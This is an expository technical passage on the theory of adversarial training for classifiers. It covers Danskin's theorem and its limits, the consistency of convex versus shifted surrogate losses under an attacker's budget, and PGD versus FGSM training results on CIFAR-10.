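Networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs have a convex reformulation. Each hidden unit splits the training examples into those that turn it on and those that leave it off. For a fixed split, the unit's contribution to the output is linear in the product of its incoming weights and its outgoing weight. The reformulation lists every possible split and gives each one its own vectors in place of these products. Linear inequalities ensure that each vector produces its own split. The output is linear in the new variables, so the training loss is convex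 in them. With enough hidden units and the usual penalty on large weights, this problem has the same minimum as the original.

For adversarial training, the inequalities must also keep each unit either on or off throughout the budget around each example. The logit is then linear in δ, and the formula with ε‖w‖₁ applies again. These constraints exclude any network with a unit that switches inside a budget, so the problem's minimum is only an upper bound on the lowest possible robust loss. The number of splits can also grow roughly as the number of examples to the power of the number of inputs, which makes the problem intractable for images unless the defender uses only a sample of the splits.

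### Danskin's theorem

In ordinary practice, the defender runs PGD on the image, treats the resulting δ as a constant, and differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. But the worst δ depends on the weights, so it is not obvious that the defender may ignore this dependence. The usual justification is a theorem that Danskin published in 1967. Mądry and colleagues state it for a loss whose gradient in θ is continuous and a closed, bounded set of allowed changes. If the weights move in a direction h, the robust loss initially changes at the rate

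max over δ* of h·∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

where δ* runs over all the changes that attain the highest loss. If there is only one such change, the robust loss is differentiable, and its gradient is the ordinary gradient at that change.

Mądry and colleagues conclude from this that a step against the gradient at any worst-case change lowers the robust loss, provided that the gradient is not zero. They prove that the robust loss rises along the gradient and infer that it falls in the opposite direction. This inference is valid for a differentiable function, but a function can rise in both directions from a kink, as |x| does at zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the gradient step raises the robust loss at every learning rate.

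The problem occurs even with a linear classifier. Let w = (1, 0) and b = 0, and take the input (0.4, 0) with label 1 and a budget of 0.3. The attacker lowers the first value to 0.1. The second value has no effect on the score, so every choice from −0.3 to 0.3 gives the same loss. If the attack returns (0.1, 0.3), the gradient step moves the weights in that direction.

| | Loss at w = (1, 0) | Loss at w = (1.1, 0.3) |
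|---|---|---|
| Attacked input (0.1, 0.3) | 0.644 | 0.598 |
| Attacked input (0.1, −0.3) | 0.644 | 0.683 |
| Worst case | 0.644 | 0.683 |

The step lowers the loss on the perturbation that the attack found but raises it on another that was just as bad. A shorter step in the same direction still raises the worst-case loss, though by less. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also attributes this flaw to relying on a single adversarial example.

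Ties like this can matter in adversarial training even though they require a weight of exactly zero. The training drives a pixel's weight towards zero whenever the attack can cancel the pixel's difference between the classes. Once the weight is near zero, an ordinary step can overshoot it, with much the same result as a tie.

If the robust loss is convex in the weights, training with shrinking steps converges, a guarantee that deep networks lack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) quotes a version of Danskin's theorem for the convex case, which states that the gradient of the loss at any worst-case change to the input is a subgradient of the robust loss. A small step against a subgradient may raise the robust loss, but it still brings the weights closer to the minimum.

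Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, which uses several adversarial examples for the same image to approximate the direction of steepest descent for all of them together. In the example above, averaging the gradients at (0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, −0.3) gives a step along (0.1, 0), which lowers both losses. On CIFAR-10, their method gained robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. The objection to the proof is correct, but it has not led to a better standard method, because PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, which are the usual kind. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

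PGD may also stop at a local maximum, which violates a more basic condition of the theorem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) therefore acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, and relies on adversarial training working well in practice. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the global maximum within some smaller set of changes, so the training step makes progress against an attacker limited to that set. They add that ReLUs make the gradient discontinuous only at exceptional points, which training should never encounter.

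### Does the lowest robust loss mean the fewest errors?

Even if training reaches the lowest possible robust loss, it may not reach the lowest robust 0-1 risk, which is what the defender wants. This risk is the share of examples for which some perturbation within the budget causes an error. A surrogate loss is consistent if driving its average toward the minimum always drives the average 0-1 loss toward its minimum too. Calibration is the same requirement at a single input, where the label is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise.

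Most of this theory covers two-class problems with losses of the form φ(y·f(x)), where f(x) is the classifier's score. For example, the logistic loss is φ(t) = log(1 + exp(−t)). Without an attacker, a convex φ is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero. The logistic loss and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − t), both meet this condition.

*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that no convex loss is calibrated for the robust 0-1 loss with linear classifiers. The paper fixes the length of w at 1 and uses an L2 budget ε, so the attacker can lower y·f(x) by at most ε.

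The failure occurs at an input whose two labels are equally likely. If the classifier gives this input the score α, the average surrogate loss is ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α), and by convexity

½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ≥ φ(0)

A score of zero therefore always minimises the surrogate, but it maximises the robust 0-1 risk. When the score is between −ε and ε, the attacker can cause an error whichever label is true, so the risk is 1. A score outside this range is safe for one of the two labels, which halves the risk. The table uses ε = 0.3 and compares the logistic loss with a non-convex alternative, the shifted sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(t − 1)).

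| Score α | Robust 0-1 risk | Average logistic loss | Average shifted sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.731 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.698 | 0.729 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.720 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.690 |

For the logistic loss, φ(α) + φ(−α) is smallest at a score of α = 0. For the shifted sigmoid, which is calibrated, the sum is smaller when α is far from zero. The shift is essential because without it the sum equals 1 for every α.

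How uncertain the labels must be for a convex loss to fail depends on the loss. In a later correction, Bao and colleagues show that the hinge loss is calibrated if η stays away from ½ by any fixed amount, and that the logistic loss is calibrated if |2η − 1| stays above tanh(ε/2). With ε = 0.1, the logistic loss doesn't meet this condition only at inputs where η is between about 0.475 and 0.525.

The paper's experiments support non-convex losses less strongly than it suggests. The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell the MNIST digit 0 from each of the other digits, and measured the robust error for a budget of 0.1. The table shows four of the nine tasks.

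| Task | Ramp | Shifted sigmoid | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 8.7% | 32.1% |
| 0 or 4 | 6.9% | 9.3% | 7.2% | 26.9% |
| 0 or 5 | 23.3% | 34.0% | 23.3% | 26.9% |
| 0 or 7 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 9.0% | 30.2% |

Bao and colleagues write that the non-convex losses did better, especially the ramp loss, a capped hinge loss. But the convex hinge loss beat the calibrated sigmoid in seven of the nine tasks. The ramp loss did best overall even though its shift in this test was 0.5, and their condition for calibration requires a shift between 0.9 and 1.1, so calibration cannot explain the ranking.

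### Corrections and extensions

*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) extends the negative result to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It also covers the worst-case value of a convex loss within the perturbation budget, which adversarial training minimises.

Awasthi and colleagues also correct an error in the original paper by Bao and colleagues, which stated that a calibrated loss is also consistent. This is true in ordinary classification when the classifier can be any function. With an attacker, the errors at one input depend on the scores at nearby inputs, so getting each input right separately is not enough. Awasthi and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers, no continuous loss of y·f(x), convex or not, is consistent on every distribution. Bao and colleagues have since withdrawn their statement.

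In one simulation, Awasthi and colleagues placed inputs on a circle and made the labels noisy in one quarter of it. The hinge, logistic, ramp and sigmoid losses all led to nearly the same line, about 37 degrees from the best one. Robust error was modestly higher, at about 52.6% instead of 50.0%, for the three losses whose error they report.

In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) object that both earlier papers count a score of exactly zero as an error for either label. Under that definition, convex losses fail even without an attacker. At an input with two equally likely labels, a score of zero minimises the surrogate but has a 0-1 risk of 1, when ½ is possible. The objection is sound, but the negative result still holds when zero counts as a prediction of label 1. Meunier and colleagues prove that, under this definition, no convex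 loss is calibrated or consistent when the classifier can be any measurable function, which in practice means any function. Scores very close to zero, positive at some points within the attacker's budget and negative at others, cause the same failure.

They conjectured that shifted losses such as the sigmoid above are consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, confirmed this with an exact criterion. When the classifier can be any measurable function, a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

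the lowest value of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) is below φ(0)

For the shifted sigmoid, the average falls towards ½ as α grows, well below the value of 0.731 at zero. No convex loss can meet the criterion. This does not contradict the result of Awasthi and colleagues, who allow only linear classifiers.

Frank and Niles-Weed also give a counterexample for convex losses. Both classes have the same uniform distribution on a ball, and the attacker's budget equals the ball's diameter, so the attacker can move any input to any other. Let the score be 1/n at the centre and −1/n everywhere else. As n grows, the worst-case surrogate loss approaches φ(0), the lowest possible value. But for every n, the attacker can move any input to a point where the score has the wrong sign, so the robust error is 100%, while a constant label would give 50%.

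### Separable data

The counterexample uses two identical classes, so it leaves open what happens when the classes differ. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) shows that for distributions with a density, a convex loss with a negative slope at zero is consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique, apart from regions where the choice of label makes no difference. For two bell curves of equal width, this classifier is unique if ε is less than half the distance between their centres. With a larger ε, the defender can do no better than give every input the same label, and the classifier is not unique because either label is equally good.

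If the two classes lie more than 2ε apart, some classifier makes no errors under attack. Meunier and colleagues prove that every loss that is calibrated in the ordinary sense is then adversarially consistent, including the logistic loss. The reason is simple. Whenever the budget contains an error, the worst-case loss is at least φ(0), so

robust error ≤ average worst-case loss / φ(0)

and driving the loss to zero drives the error to zero as well. For the logistic loss φ(0) is log 2, so an average worst-case loss of 0.07 guarantees a robust error of at most about 10%. The same bound holds for cross-entropy with any number of classes, because a misclassified input always has a cross-entropy of at least log 2. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, proves further bounds of this kind for data on which some robust errors are unavoidable.

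Image classification is probably close to the separable case. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, two pictures with different labels are far enough apart if any one of their 3,072 values differs by more than 16 brightness levels. Different photographs nearly always differ by that much, and few are so ambiguous that two labels are equally likely. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that uncalibrated losses may explain why robust accuracy is so much lower than ordinary accuracy. If the classes are separable, the theorem suggests other causes, such as too few training images, networks that cannot represent a robust classifier, or an attack that misses the worst case.

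When the choice of classifiers is narrow, minimising a loss can leave robust errors even on separable data. Awasthi and colleagues placed two classes on line segments that a linear classifier can separate with no robust errors. Minimising the hinge, ramp, sigmoid or logistic loss still left a robust error of 7% to 8%, because no linear classifier with weights of fixed length could bring these losses to zero. A steeper ramp loss could reach zero, and minimising it removed all the robust errors. The bound above also requires the true worst-case loss, which PGD may underestimate, so a low training loss under PGD does not guarantee a low robust error.

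### Training against a different attack

The theorems concern the loss that the defender minimises. During training, the attacker can maximise a different loss, such as the margin loss, and Robey and colleagues argue that it should. With more than two classes, the perturbation that maximises the margin loss may not maximise the defender's cross-entropy, in which case Danskin's theorem no longer applies.

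Robey and colleagues trained networks against their margin-based attack, BETA, while the weights still minimised cross-entropy. They mainly studied robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy starts to fall on test images during training while it keeps rising on training images. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training with PGD on the cross-entropy showed this decline, and training with BETA did not. Networks trained with BETA were about as robust as those trained with standard methods. A defender who uses cross-entropy can avoid much of the decline by keeping a copy of the network from before it began, so BETA improves stability more than peak robustness. BETA also takes a lot of computation, since it runs nine searches per image at every training step on CIFAR-10.

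How thoroughly the attack searches can matter far more than which loss it uses. Mądry and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture against FGSM and PGD, with cross-entropy both times and ε = 8/255.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Against FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

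The network trained against FGSM classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones, so FGSM's changes were helping it. Training had lowered the loss at the one point FGSM produces for each image but left errors elsewhere in the perturbation budget. Seven steps of PGD found such an error for every test image.
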